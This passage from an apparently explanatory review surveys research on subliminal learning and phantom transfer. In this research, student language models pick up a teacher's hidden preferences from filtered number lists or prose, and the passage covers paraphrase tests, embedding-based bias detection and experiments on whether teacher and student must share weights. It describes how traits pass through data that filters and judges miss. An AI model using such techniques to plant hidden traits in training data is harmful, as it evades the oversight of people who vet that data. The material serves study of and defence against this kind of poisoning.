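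Yanagisawa and colleagues ran that comparison on worked solutions to school maths problems, written by teacher models with a favourite animal. The original prompts all ended with the same instruction to show the reasoning and give only a number as the answer. GPT-5 wrote 5,184 versions of this instruction, and each training example got one at random. This is a mild intervention, because the maths questions and the teachers' solutions didn't change. Most of the models also showed little transfer that rewording could prevent. With the original prompts, training on the biased solutions raised the probability of the target animal by 13.3 percentage points in Gemma, but by about one point or less in the three Qwen models and Llama.

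It isn't obvious why new prompts should weaken transfer when the replies are the same. One plausible reason is that the teacher's preference for owls changed its word probabilities after one particular prompt. After a different prompt, the student starts from a different internal state, and a preference for owls may no longer be the easiest way to make the same words more likely. Weaker transfer after rewording is therefore evidence that the learning depends on context. It doesn't favour either meaning or shared parameters as the channel, because a student could also learn a real association between words and owls that depends just as much on context.

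### When an unrelated model rewords the replies

Having an unrelated model reword the text comes closest to separating transfer through meaning from transfer through shared parameters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that student models from other families picked up preferences from filtered prose, and that rewording by another model usually weakened the transfer without ending it.

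If a trait survives rewording by an unrelated model, that is evidence that other models can read the signal carrying it. Suppose an owl-loving teacher writes "displays" slightly more often than "shows" because of some accident in its weights. An unrelated rewriter treats the two words as interchangeable and chooses between them according to its own tendencies, so most of the teacher's excess of "displays" disappears. Suppose instead that the teacher tends to describe things as quiet, watchful and nocturnal. The rewriter may change every one of those words, but if it keeps the sense it will write something like "silent" and "after dark", and the association with owls survives. The rewriter must be able to represent a signal that survives in this way, though a person or a model acting as judge might not notice it.

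Rewriters copy many words, especially from short texts, and copied words keep whatever traces they had. If the student is the same model as the teacher, a trait might therefore partly survive rewording because of the copied words. This explanation mostly fails if the student belongs to another family, because under the parameter-level account such traces would have no effect on it. A trait that both survives rewording and passes to another family is therefore much stronger evidence against that account than one that only survives rewording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations during pretraining that link subtle patterns of wording and framing to particular subjects, though they haven't identified the patterns.

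The weakening is harder to interpret, because rewording can blur associations as well as remove traces of the weights.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Shah and colleagues found that influence reaches a different model more readily through natural language than through numbers. This fits the idea that prose has room for associations that many models share, while number lists have very little. Conclusions drawn from reworded prose may therefore not apply to the original experiment, which used number lists that can't be usefully paraphrased.

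### Finding the topic in an average

If filtered prose really does carry associations that unrelated models can read, it should be possible to find them without training a student. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, did this for the kind of prose that Draganov and colleagues studied. They used Sentence-BERT, a small network that converts a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each prompt $q$ and reply $a$ in a dataset $D$, they took the vector of the reply, $\phi(a)$, and subtracted the average vector of replies to the same prompt from a set $R$ of unbiased models. Then they averaged over the whole dataset:

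$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\left(\phi(a) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{m\in R}\phi(m(q))\right)$$

Here $m(q)$ is model $m$'s reply to the prompt. Subtracting removes the prompt's topic, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single replies, which leaves the direction in which the whole dataset leans.

Averaging many replies can reveal a lean that is invisible in any one of them. Suppose each reply is shifted towards Catholicism by a fiftieth of the normal variation between replies, which is too little for any judge to see in a single text. In the average of 10,000 independent replies, the random variation is 100 times smaller, so the shift is twice as large as the variation that remains.

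Jürß and Liò compared the dataset's vector with the vectors of several hundred candidate terms and took the twenty closest. They counted a topic as detected if any of the twenty was related to it. To score the result they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the true and false positives (TP, FP) with the true and false negatives (TN, FN):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

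The coefficient is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. When the researchers knew which model had written the data (the teacher) and could use an unbiased version of it for the subtraction, the coefficient was 0.83. The method detected the right topic in 97% of cases and a wrong one in 7% of comparisons. When they had to treat the teacher as unknown and subtract the replies of two other models, the coefficient fell to 0.46, with 57% correct detections and 11% false ones.

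The higher figure is the best of several configurations. It depended on a further correction for terms that lie close to nearly every dataset, without which the same setup scored 0.52. A general vocabulary of 50,000 words scored 0.75 even without the correction, so the signal doesn't depend on one lucky choice of configuration. The terms that counted as related were largely ones that filtering had already removed from the data, so the signal doesn't come from obvious words left in by mistake. Sentence-BERT also did better than an average of separate word vectors, at 0.78 against 0.50 on the general vocabulary with the correction, which suggests that part of the signal lies in how words combine.

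Sentence-BERT recovered the topic from filtered prose even though it shares no weights with the teachers, which is direct evidence that the prose carries a meaning-level signal. Its mistakes are also the kind such a signal would produce. Even with the teacher known, the method confused Ronald Reagan with Joseph Stalin, and New York City with the United Kingdom.

The same bias showed up differently in different teachers' data. For a bias towards the United Kingdom, the words closest to GPT-4.1's data included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". Gemma's data lay closer to "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub", and Qwen's to "Enjoy", "Celebrate" and "Welcome". So a signal can be characteristic of one teacher without depending on its weights in the way the parameter-level account requires. Even if only GPT-4.1 favours "bloke", any model trained on English text can connect the word with Britain. The connection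 between "Celebrate" and Britain is much less obvious, which may be part of why detection is harder when the teacher is unknown.

Jürß and Liò measured a signal in the datasets but did not test whether students learn from it. A dataset could lean detectably towards Catholicism while the student gets its preference from something else. To test this, they propose checking whether a teacher's vocabulary predicts how well its bias transfers. Their method also detects only the topic. A dataset that argues against the Catholic Church could produce much the same vector as one that favours it, so the method can't explain why students come to prefer the target.

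The same method would be worth trying on Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases. Their fidelity judges read one paraphrase at a time and their frequency tables counted one word at a time, so both could miss a weak pattern spread across many paraphrases. If the average embedding of the dolphin-loving teacher's sentences about microscopes and canyons shifted towards sea-related topics, associations could explain at least some of the 19-point gain. If there were no shift, traces of the teacher's weights would be a more likely explanation, though Sentence-BERT is a small network and might miss associations that a larger model could use.

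## How close must the teacher's and student's weights be?

A strong preference passes reliably through number lists only when the student starts from the same finished weights as the teacher. A much weaker preference sometimes passes to students whose weights are quite different. The parameter-level account explains the strong transfer well but does not easily explain the weak one. The mathematical argument behind the account helps show why, because it guarantees less than people often assume.

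### Why a matched student moves towards its teacher

Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\Delta$. The student has no access to $\Delta$. It trains only to match some visible output of the teacher, such as the logits for the next number in a list. Let $a_0$ be the student's visible output on an input $x$, let $a_T$ be the teacher's, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the visible output. If the student minimises the squared difference between the two outputs, then, as Madl derives, its first update is

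$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J^\top(a_T-a_0)\right] \approx \eta F\Delta, \qquad F=\mathbb{E}_x\left[J^\top J\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The approximation holds because a small $\Delta$ changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$. The student then uses the same $J$ in reverse, to turn the gap in outputs back into a change in weights. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its product with $\Delta$:

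$$\Delta^\top\delta \approx \eta\,\Delta^\top F\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

$F$ is positive semidefinite because an average of squares can't be negative. The student's first update therefore can't point away from $\Delta$, though it can be at right angles to $\Delta$ if the teacher's change had no effect on the visible output.

Much the same holds for language models. Training on the teacher's full probabilities puts another positive semidefinite matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$. Training on the teacher's sampled tokens gives the same update on average, but each token gives only a noisy estimate of that update, which is one reason training a student takes thousands of lists.

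A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its visible output is $2a+b$ and its trait is $a$. The teacher and student both start with both weights at zero. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by $(1,0)$, which raises its trait by 1 and its visible output by 2. The student is trained only to close the gap of 2 in visible output. Since $a$ affects the output twice as strongly as $b$, gradient descent changes $a$ twice as much, and the update is proportional to $2\times(2,1)=(4,2)$. The student's trait rises even though it isn't part of the training target. If training continues until the outputs match, the student's weights reach $(0.8,0.4)$, which gives it four-fifths of the teacher's trait.

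Suppose instead that the student's visible output is $-a+2b$, with the same gap of 2 to close. Its update is then proportional to $2\times(-1,2)=(-2,4)$, which lowers the trait. When the outputs match, the student is at $(-0.4,0.8)$, so it has learned the visible task perfectly but has less of the trait than it started with.

A mismatched student whose visible output is $a+b$ would gain some of the trait instead of losing it. The argument doesn't establish whether mismatched students gain or lose the trait, which depends on how their weights happen to connect the output to it. Over many unrelated students, these gains and losses should roughly cancel, so a consistent gain would need some connection that the models have in common.

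### What the argument leaves out

The guarantee covers one small step. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, write the change in the student's squared distance from the teacher as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta^\top\Delta$$

The second term brings the student closer, but the first grows with the square of the step size. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.1 cuts the squared distance from 1 to 0.4. A step size of 0.4 overshoots and leaves the student as far from the teacher as it began, and a larger step size moves it further away.

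Moving towards the teacher always raises the trait if the teacher's own change was a small gradient step on the trait, because $\Delta$ then points in the direction that raises the trait fastest. Cloud and colleagues proved this case. If the teacher changed in some other way, the student's update can have a component along $\Delta$ and still lower the trait. Suppose the trait in the example were $a-3b$. The teacher's move of $(1,0)$ would raise it by 1, but the matched student's update of $(4,2)$ would lower it by 2, since $4-6=-2$.

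The argument also doesn't cover two features of the usual experiments. First, most students train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight separately, which can break the guarantee. Second, the teacher in the standard owl experiment has a system prompt but unchanged weights, so $\Delta$ is zero. Applying the argument requires imagining a small weight change that would have the same effect on the output as the prompt.

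Finally, the result does not establish the size of the effect. A student could move towards its teacher at every step and still gain too little of the trait to measure.

### From one step to thousands

Researchers have tested the argument mostly on small image networks, because they can calculate every gradient in them. The standard task comes from Cloud and colleagues. A network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The trait is the ability to recognise digits, which the student never practises. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

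Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked students throughout training in 100 runs with three auxiliary outputs. The students averaged 55% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76% across runs. At each step, the researchers compared the direction that would match the auxiliary outputs with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine between them was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The alignment that the argument predicts for the first step therefore persists through training, and its small effects add up.

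To test whether the updates' tendency to improve digit recognition causes the transfer, Kitkana and Arora removed it. They subtracted any component of an update that would improve digit recognition and kept the rest. The students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but their digit accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance. Updates that happened to harm digit recognition went through unchanged, which could have cancelled some transfer by other routes. Still, such a large drop without visibly worse performance on the auxiliary outputs is strong evidence that the tendency matters.

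Reducing the lean early in training had much less effect. Kitkana and Arora tried a penalty that kept the student's outputs near their original values during the first of five passes through the data and then gradually faded. Digit recognition improved more slowly at first but caught up as the penalty weakened, reaching 49%.

Madl used the same kind of network to ask how much transfer to expect. The score he proposed, called coverage, is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change:

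$$\text{coverage}=\cos(\delta,\Delta)\approx\frac{\Delta^\top F\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert F\Delta\rVert}$$

An experimenter can calculate coverage before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise image, the rank correlation between coverage and the student's final digit accuracy was about 0.95. The raw size of the first update predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36, because some noise images produced large updates that had little to do with digits.

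Madl also predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points. One of the five contained only fine detail. Madl had expected it to transfer little because digits are smooth shapes, but the accuracy predicted from its coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Coverage was only 0.056, so most of the student's first update was still unrelated to the teacher's change.

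When teacher and student started from different random weights, the overlap between the student's update and the teacher's change was zero or negative, and the students' performance stayed at chance. This is consistent with the two-weight example. But the theory fits best when fine-tuning is brief. As teachers trained for longer, the cosine between the student's actual first update and $F\Delta$ fell from 0.98 to 0.87. In a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, the correlation between coverage and transfer was only 0.45.

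The same accumulation might explain why more data sometimes strengthens transfer in larger models. Hatami and colleagues trained vision-language models to count shapes and then write numbers from a range set by the count. When the teacher had a favourite animal, students from the same base model chose that animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than controls. They note that the effect should grow with the number of examples only while the examples, on average, keep pushing the student towards the teacher. They tested no students from a different base model, so their results are consistent with the argument but can't show that a shared starting point is necessary.

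### Which weights have to match

In the digit task, most of the student's starting weights can differ from the teacher's. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the student's starting weights with new random numbers. Transfer became less efficient when they replaced both hidden layers, but it recovered with enough auxiliary outputs. Replacing the weights that produce the auxiliary outputs severely suppressed transfer. Replacing the weights that produce the digit outputs kept the student at chance, however many auxiliary outputs it had.

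The hidden layers turn an image into an internal description, and the output layers compute their results from it. Each auxiliary output is a fixed function of that description. If the teacher and student share the weights that define enough of these functions, the student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs only by building a similar description, whatever its hidden layers looked like at first. The digit outputs, which this training leaves untouched, can then use the description if they resemble the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues got transfer even when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when the student was a convolutional network, which processes images in small patches.

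This doesn't conflict with the failures Madl found, because the models' starting weights in those experiments also differed in the output layers. But it narrows the parameter-level account, since the teacher and student may only need to share the way they turn internal states into outputs. Matching all their weights is one way to ensure that.

The implications of this for language models are less clear, because they have a single output layer for all tokens. The unembedding matrix produces the logits for both "417" and "owl", so an experimenter can't replace one readout and keep the other. Two separately trained language models have different unembedding matrices, although according to Madl, the matrices relate words to each other in similar ways.

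Madl gave a pretrained language model an extra output layer of frozen random numbers. The teacher learned to favour one token through changes to its other layers, with the unembedding matrix fixed. Students then trained only to match the teacher's outputs from the random layer. For each of sixteen random layers, Madl compared a student from the teacher's base model with a student from a different base model. The student that shared the teacher's base model acquired more of the preference in all sixteen comparisons. If the base model made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 tries.

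The effect was small, though. The favoured token's probability reached 0.048 in students with the shared start and 0.016 in the others. The other students also matched the random outputs slightly less well, removing 87% of the initial error instead of 97%, but that difference seems too small to explain a threefold gap in probability. The result resembles the two-weight student that learns the visible task without the trait. With effects this small, the experiment supports the direction of the prediction but provides little evidence of how much a shared start matters in practice.

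### Language models that share part of their history

Tang and colleagues measured how close the teacher's and student's weights must be in language models of the same size and architecture, using sampled number lists. Before pretraining, a model's weights are random numbers, called its initialization. A separate random choice sets the order of its training text. Published variants of Pythia-160M are supposed to change the initialization, the data order, or both, while keeping everything else fixed, so researchers can test which part of a shared history matters.

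In the mathematical argument, a shared initialization means that teacher and student have the same weights when fine-tuning starts. For two Pythia models, it means only that they had the same weights before 143,000 steps of pretraining, and those weights may have become very different since.

Three of the published variants were mislabelled. They were supposed to have new initializations and the original data order. Their weights differed from Pythia-160M's at step 0 but were identical to them at step 1. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by checking the rows of the weight matrices that belong to unused tokens. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, so the direction identifies the model's initialization. The researchers therefore pretrained two new models with different initializations, and a fresh copy of Pythia-160M for comparison.

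The mislabelled models had the same initialization and data order as Pythia-160M. The only known difference at the start was in the optimizer, which had kept a record of one gradient calculated from the discarded weights. By the end of pretraining, the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the text in a different order, and transfer was much weaker than between identical models. The fresh copy of Pythia-160M was trained with the original recipe, but on eight graphics processors instead of 32, which changes how small rounding errors accumulate. Transfer between it and the original was also only about as strong as between models with different data orders. In practice, then, repeating the recipe isn't enough to give two models a shared start, and they need to begin from the same file of finished weights.

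### Counting students that beat every control

For the main experiment, Tang and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning a model to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of its continuations. The researchers measured the probability of the animal as the completion of fifty new sentence openings. They used ten teachers for each pair of models and each animal, and trained students under at least thirty combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, with one control student per combination.

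Many settings produce no transfer, so an average could hide an effect that appears in only some of them. For each pair of models, Tang and colleagues took the highest probability that any control student gave the animal, and counted each student above that maximum as an exceedance. Suppose the highest of 30 controls gives "dog" a probability of 3%. If 60 of 300 students are above 3%, the share of exceedances is 20%.

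Some students would beat the controls' maximum by luck, particularly as there are ten times as many students as controls. To estimate how many, the researchers took the ten students and one control for each combination of settings and picked one of the eleven at random to count as the control. They then found the new controls' maximum and counted how many of the other models beat it, repeating the whole procedure 20,000 times. If training on the teacher's numbers made no difference, the real count should look like these shuffled ones.

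In every condition, more students exceeded the highest control in the real data than in any of the shuffles. For Pythia models that shared neither initialization nor data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students did so, while 95% of the shuffles gave counts of 586 or fewer. The table gives the share of students that exceeded the highest control and the size of the effect among those students only, measured as the rise in the animal's probability over the matching control, in percentage points.

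| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median effect among them | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia-160M | Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia-160M | Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia-160M | Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo-1B | Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo-1B | Initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
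| OLMo-1B | Text, different initialization | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-1B | Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate what a typical student gains. The 0.8-point median for Pythia students that share no weights with their teacher excludes more than four-fifths of those students. The conditions also contain different mixtures of animals, and dogs transferred more strongly than the rest.

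Comparisons with matching settings, which include all students, avoid both problems. For dogs, students from the teacher's own model gained about 45 points more than students from models that shared neither initialization nor data order with it. Sharing an initialization closed only about seven points of that gap. Sharing only the data order did not detectably narrow the gap, so the table's small differences between "data order only" and "neither" probably mean little.

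### Does anything really reach the unrelated students?

The exceedance test shows that training on the teacher's numbers affects some unrelated students, but on its own it doesn't show that they consistently gain the preference. If the numbers pushed some students towards dogs and others away from them at random, more students than usual would still end up above the highest control. A higher average wouldn't show a consistent gain either, because a probability that starts near 1% can rise much further than it can fall.

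Where a preference for dogs passed between different Pythia models strongly enough to measure, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 points, while none of the nine other animals rose by more than 0.1 points. This is better evidence of transfer, because random disturbance would not systematically favour the teacher's animal. However, this check covers only the strongest cases, and preferences for lions were hard to detect when Pythia models shared only their data order (p = 0.057).

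The transfer between unrelated models looks real but weak. The parameter-level account predicts the large advantage for identical models, but not a consistent gain when teacher and student share neither an initialization nor a data order. However, all the Pythia models in these comparisons were trained on the same text, and they could have learned the same weak associations between numbers and animals from it.

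The OLMo results make the role of initialization less certain. Tang and colleagues used models pretrained on three different collections of text and tested the transfer of a preference for elephants. Identical models again did best, by 8 to 9 points on average, but sharing only an initialization gave no detectable advantage over sharing nothing. Among the mismatched models, students that shared the teacher's text but not its initialization had the largest share of exceedances. This would fit the idea of common associations, but the difference wasn't significant and comes from only three pairs of models.

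One possible reason for the contrast is that the OLMo models with a shared initialization were trained on different text, whereas the Pythia models were trained on the same text in a different order. Different text could erase more of what two models' starting weights had in common. The experiments can't confirm this, because they don't compare the two changes within the same family.

The length of training affects all of these comparisons. Average transfer between identical Pythia models peaked after three to ten passes through the data and had fallen by the twentieth, when transfer between different Pythia models was still rising. Training for that long also made the Pythia students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the strongest transfer between different models may not occur in normal use. However, weaker transfer between different models was detectable much earlier, and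 OLMo students became hardly any worse at predicting ordinary text.

Tang and colleagues compared identical and different students of the same teachers 72 times in Pythia. The identical student was ahead throughout training in 70 of these comparisons. In the other two, a different model overtook it after at least ten passes. The teacher in both was a retrained Pythia whose own students had lost most of their early gains.

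The advantage of identical models also depends on the kind of training data. When Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on the teacher's full probabilities, every student gained more of the teacher's animal preference than its control did, and identical models had no consistent advantage. Those probabilities include that of the animal's name, so this result doesn't show that number lists can carry a preference equally well between unrelated models.

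### Good teachers, good students

The distance between two models' weights can't fully explain how strongly traits transfer, because distance is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. The retrained Pythia that became a better teacher than its identical students passed a preference for dogs quite strongly to two other Pythia models but received little of it from either. The original Pythia-160M received much of the preference from its retrained copies but passed little to them.

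Tang and colleagues tested a model's ability to teach a trait separately from its ability to learn one. They used thirteen checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single model from between steps 75,000 and 143,000 of its pretraining. They paired a teacher made from each checkpoint with a student made from each, for 169 combinations, and trained the students on the teachers' numbers. If weak transfer at an early checkpoint came from a poor student, numbers from the same early teacher should work on later students, whereas a later student would not help much if the teacher was the problem.

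Both abilities improved during pretraining, at different times. A preference passed only weakly between two early checkpoints, even though the early teachers had learned to name the chosen animal almost perfectly. A simple formula describes most of the grid:

$$M_{ts}\approx a_t b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the transfer from a teacher made at checkpoint $t$ to a student made at checkpoint $s$. The factor $a_t$ is the strength of checkpoint $t$ as a teacher, and $b_s$ is the strength of checkpoint $s$ as a student. The last term adds transfer between checkpoints that are close together in training; $c$ sets its size, and $L$ sets how quickly it fades as the checkpoints get further apart.

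Suppose checkpoint A has a teaching strength of 0.8 and a learning strength of 0.3, while B has 0.4 and 0.9. Without the closeness term, the transfer from A to B is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$, and the transfer from B to A is $0.4\times0.3=0.12$. The closeness term is the same in both directions, so it can't produce this asymmetry.

Across thirteen Pythia grids, the product alone accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation, and adding the closeness term raised this to 95% to 98%. The full formula also gave good predictions for combinations left out of the fit. It worked about as well for three of four OLMo models and noticeably worse for the fourth.

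Closeness therefore has a measurable effect, but within one model's later training it matters less than how well each checkpoint works as a teacher or student. This may not hold at larger distances, because all the checkpoints in a grid come from the same pretraining run, and even the most distant pair is more closely related than two separately trained models.

The effect of which model comes from earlier in training is clearer in the experiments with full probabilities, which used much earlier checkpoints. Teachers made from the step 2,000 checkpoint passed a preference for bears to students from late checkpoints in all 33 grids. Late teachers passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000, even though they preferred bears more strongly than the early teachers did.

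These results complicate any comparison between identical and unrelated models. A fair test of distance needs several students for each teacher and several teachers for each student, as in the grids, so that researchers can separate the abilities of individual models from how well a pair matches.

### Changing the distance with noise

The Pythia and OLMo comparisons jump from identical models to models that are already far apart. Adding random noise to the weights would let an experimenter choose the distance. Hadley and Gultepe kept the distance at zero in their noise test, because teacher and student were the same noisy copy. They altered each weight matrix $W$ by

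$$W \leftarrow W+\sigma\,\text{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\text{std}(W)$ is the standard deviation of the matrix's weights and every entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution. They set $\sigma$ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which the models could still follow instructions to write number lists. In Llama, they had to leave the attention weights unchanged.

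The increases in transfer, 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama, come from ten runs with different random seeds. The researchers measured each student's preference against the noisy model's own starting preferences, which the noise had changed only slightly. Without noise, Llama students with prompted teachers already named the target animal in almost every answer, so transfer had less room to increase. This may explain Llama's smaller increase.

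Hadley and Gultepe argue that a signal carried by accidental connections would also explain why teacher and student need the same initialization. Tang and colleagues later found transfer between models with different initializations, so the requirement can't be absolute. Because the noise test never separates the teacher's weights from the student's, it provides no direct evidence about how close they have to be.

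Noise added to the student alone would test that. The teacher would still convert its change in weights into outputs through $J$, but the student would convert the gap back through a different matrix, $J'$. The part of its first update that comes from the teacher's change would then be about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J'^\top J\right]\Delta$$

and its product with $\Delta$ would no longer be an average of squares. With a little noise, $J'$ and $J$ would still be similar and the student would usually move towards the teacher. With more noise, the guarantee would disappear. If the parameter-level channel carries the trait, transfer should therefore fall as the noise grows. If meaning carries it, transfer should hold up for as long as the student keeps the relevant associations and can learn from the data.

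A fall would still be ambiguous, because noise damages the student as well as moving it away from the teacher. A better design would add equally strong noise to both models and vary only whether the noise is the same. One student would be an exact copy of the teacher's noisy base model, and the other would have independently drawn noise. Both students would be about equally damaged, so a consistent advantage for the exact copy would have to come from the match in weights. Hadley and Gultepe did not run this comparison. At the noise level they used for Gemma, independent noise would put teacher and student about 0.14 standard deviations apart in each weight. Weaker noise could bring them much closer together than any of the separately trained models are.

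## Does a trait reach students from other model families?

A model family is a set of models that one developer built to a common design, such as Pythia or Qwen. A student from another family shares no weights with its teacher and often has a different number of them. Any trait that reaches such a student must pass through something the two models learned separately. Preferences have passed between families only weakly through number lists, and some experiments found no transfer. They have passed much better through ordinary prose and teachers' full probabilities.

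### Failures with number lists

In the original experiments, data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to GPT-4.1 nano students but not to students based on Qwen2.5, according to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides on the topic. This result and the mathematical argument about shared weights led many readers to think that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang and colleagues point out that Schrodi and colleagues later found a few modest cases of transfer between different models through numbers, but didn't investigate them systematically.

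Blank and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on number lists from each other. They then collected 5,000 answers to the usual preference questions for each animal.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Untrained model | Trained student (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Qwen | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% (0.9 to 1.6) |
| OLMo | Qwen | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% (4.6 to 5.8) |
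| OLMo | Qwen | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% (2.1 to 3.0) |
| Qwen | OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% (1.4 to 2.1) |
| Qwen | OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% (12.3 to 14.2) |
| Qwen | OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% (5.6 to 6.9) |

Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer between the models does not occur. The table rules out an effect close to the 66-point rise in cat answers that they found when Qwen taught Qwen, but it is less conclusive about small effects. OLMo students of the Qwen teacher that favored dogs named dogs slightly more often than untrained OLMo did. Tiger answers fell by five or six points in both directions of transfer, and without control students, a general shift of that size could easily hide a gain of two or three points.

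The cat preference also didn't pass between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Training on the 7B teacher's numbers changed the rate of cat answers by +0.2 points in the 0.5B model, +0.5 in the 1.5B, −3.7 in the 3B and +0.7 in the 14B. The models share a developer, a general design and a tokenizer (the scheme that divides text into tokens), so these similarities aren't enough for strong transfer.

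### Can one model's vector predict another model's numbers?

Blank and colleagues think number lists fail to cross because a steering vector for cats changes each model's numbers in its own way. To test this, they extracted vectors for ten traits, four animals and six emotions, from Qwen and OLMo separately. They then measured how well OLMo predicted the numbers of a cat-loving Qwen, first without and then with OLMo's own cat vector added to its activations, and did the same for the other traits and in the other direction. The result is the relative reduction in loss,

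$$\frac{\text{NLL}_u-\text{NLL}_s}{\text{NLL}_u}$$

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when the model predicts better. The subscripts stand for unsteered and steered. In a separate check on a single model, adding Qwen's cat vector lowered its loss on a cat-loving Qwen's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682, a reduction of about 6%.

Fine-tuning a student lowers the same loss. If a vector helps a model predict the training data, training should tend to build something like that vector into the weights. If the vector makes the predictions worse, training should have the opposite effect.

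Each model's vectors reliably helped it predict its own kind of output. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which fits the trait's failure to transfer. But they had no effect on how well OLMo predicted Qwen's unfiltered prose, in which a cat-loving Qwen could talk about cats. An OLMo student trained on that prose would almost certainly learn something about loving cats. A vector can therefore fail to improve prediction even when the data carry a meaning that the student could learn, so the failure with numbers is only moderate evidence that the numbers carry no such meaning.

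The result was different for two versions of OLMo-3-7B, an instruction-tuned one and one trained to reason at length before answering. Each version's vectors helped it predict the other's prose and numbers. On prose, the instruction-tuned version's vectors reduced its loss by 61.3% on its own text and 57.3% on the other version's. The benefit across versions was smaller for numbers, but it suggests that a preference should pass between them through number lists, although a prediction test can't show how much of it a student would acquire.

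### Small gains from a very large number of students

Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training thousands of students under many settings, each with a matching control student. They paired three versions of Pythia-160M with three of OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture, more parameters and different pretraining text. They also paired four versions of Pythia-160M with four of Pythia-410M, which has more and wider layers. All the teachers preferred dogs and wrote number lists.

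They counted the students that gave "dog" a higher probability than every control did, as they had when comparing Pythia models of the same size. The chance limit in the table is the 95th percentile of this share of students across random shuffles of students and controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance limit | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M to OLMo-1B | 15.8% | 4.4% | 2.1 |
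| OLMo-1B to Pythia-160M | 11.2% | 5.1% | 4.3 |
| Pythia-160M to 410M, same data order | 18.1% | 6.3% | 0.9 |
| Pythia-410M to 160M, same data order | 30.7% | 6.0% | 3.6 |
| Pythia-160M to 410M, different data order | 20.2% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Pythia-410M to 160M, different data order | 10.9% | 4.8% | 4.0 |

Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of all students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points among those that did. Between the two Pythia sizes, 18% did, with a median gain of 1.9 points. When teacher and student were the same Pythia-160M model, 96% of students of dog-loving teachers beat every control, and their median gain was 49 points. The trait does pass between architectures, but the effect is a small fraction of that between identical models. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between architectures.

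As with Pythia models of the same size, the strongest gains often came after so much training that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students of Pythia-160M deteriorated about as much without acquiring the preference, so the deterioration alone doesn't explain it.

### Full probabilities cross more easily

Tang and colleagues found much stronger transfer between different models when students trained on soft labels. Each student continued ordinary passages of text, then trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position. The researchers removed continuations that mentioned animals and tested whether a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 30 ordered pairs of different models, with nine students per pair.

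The preference passed to the student in 26 of the 30 pairs, with an average gain of at least two points and a 95% interval above zero in each. Twenty-four pairs consisted of two sizes of Pythia. The other six paired Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B or Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and the preference passed in all six. In the four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters.

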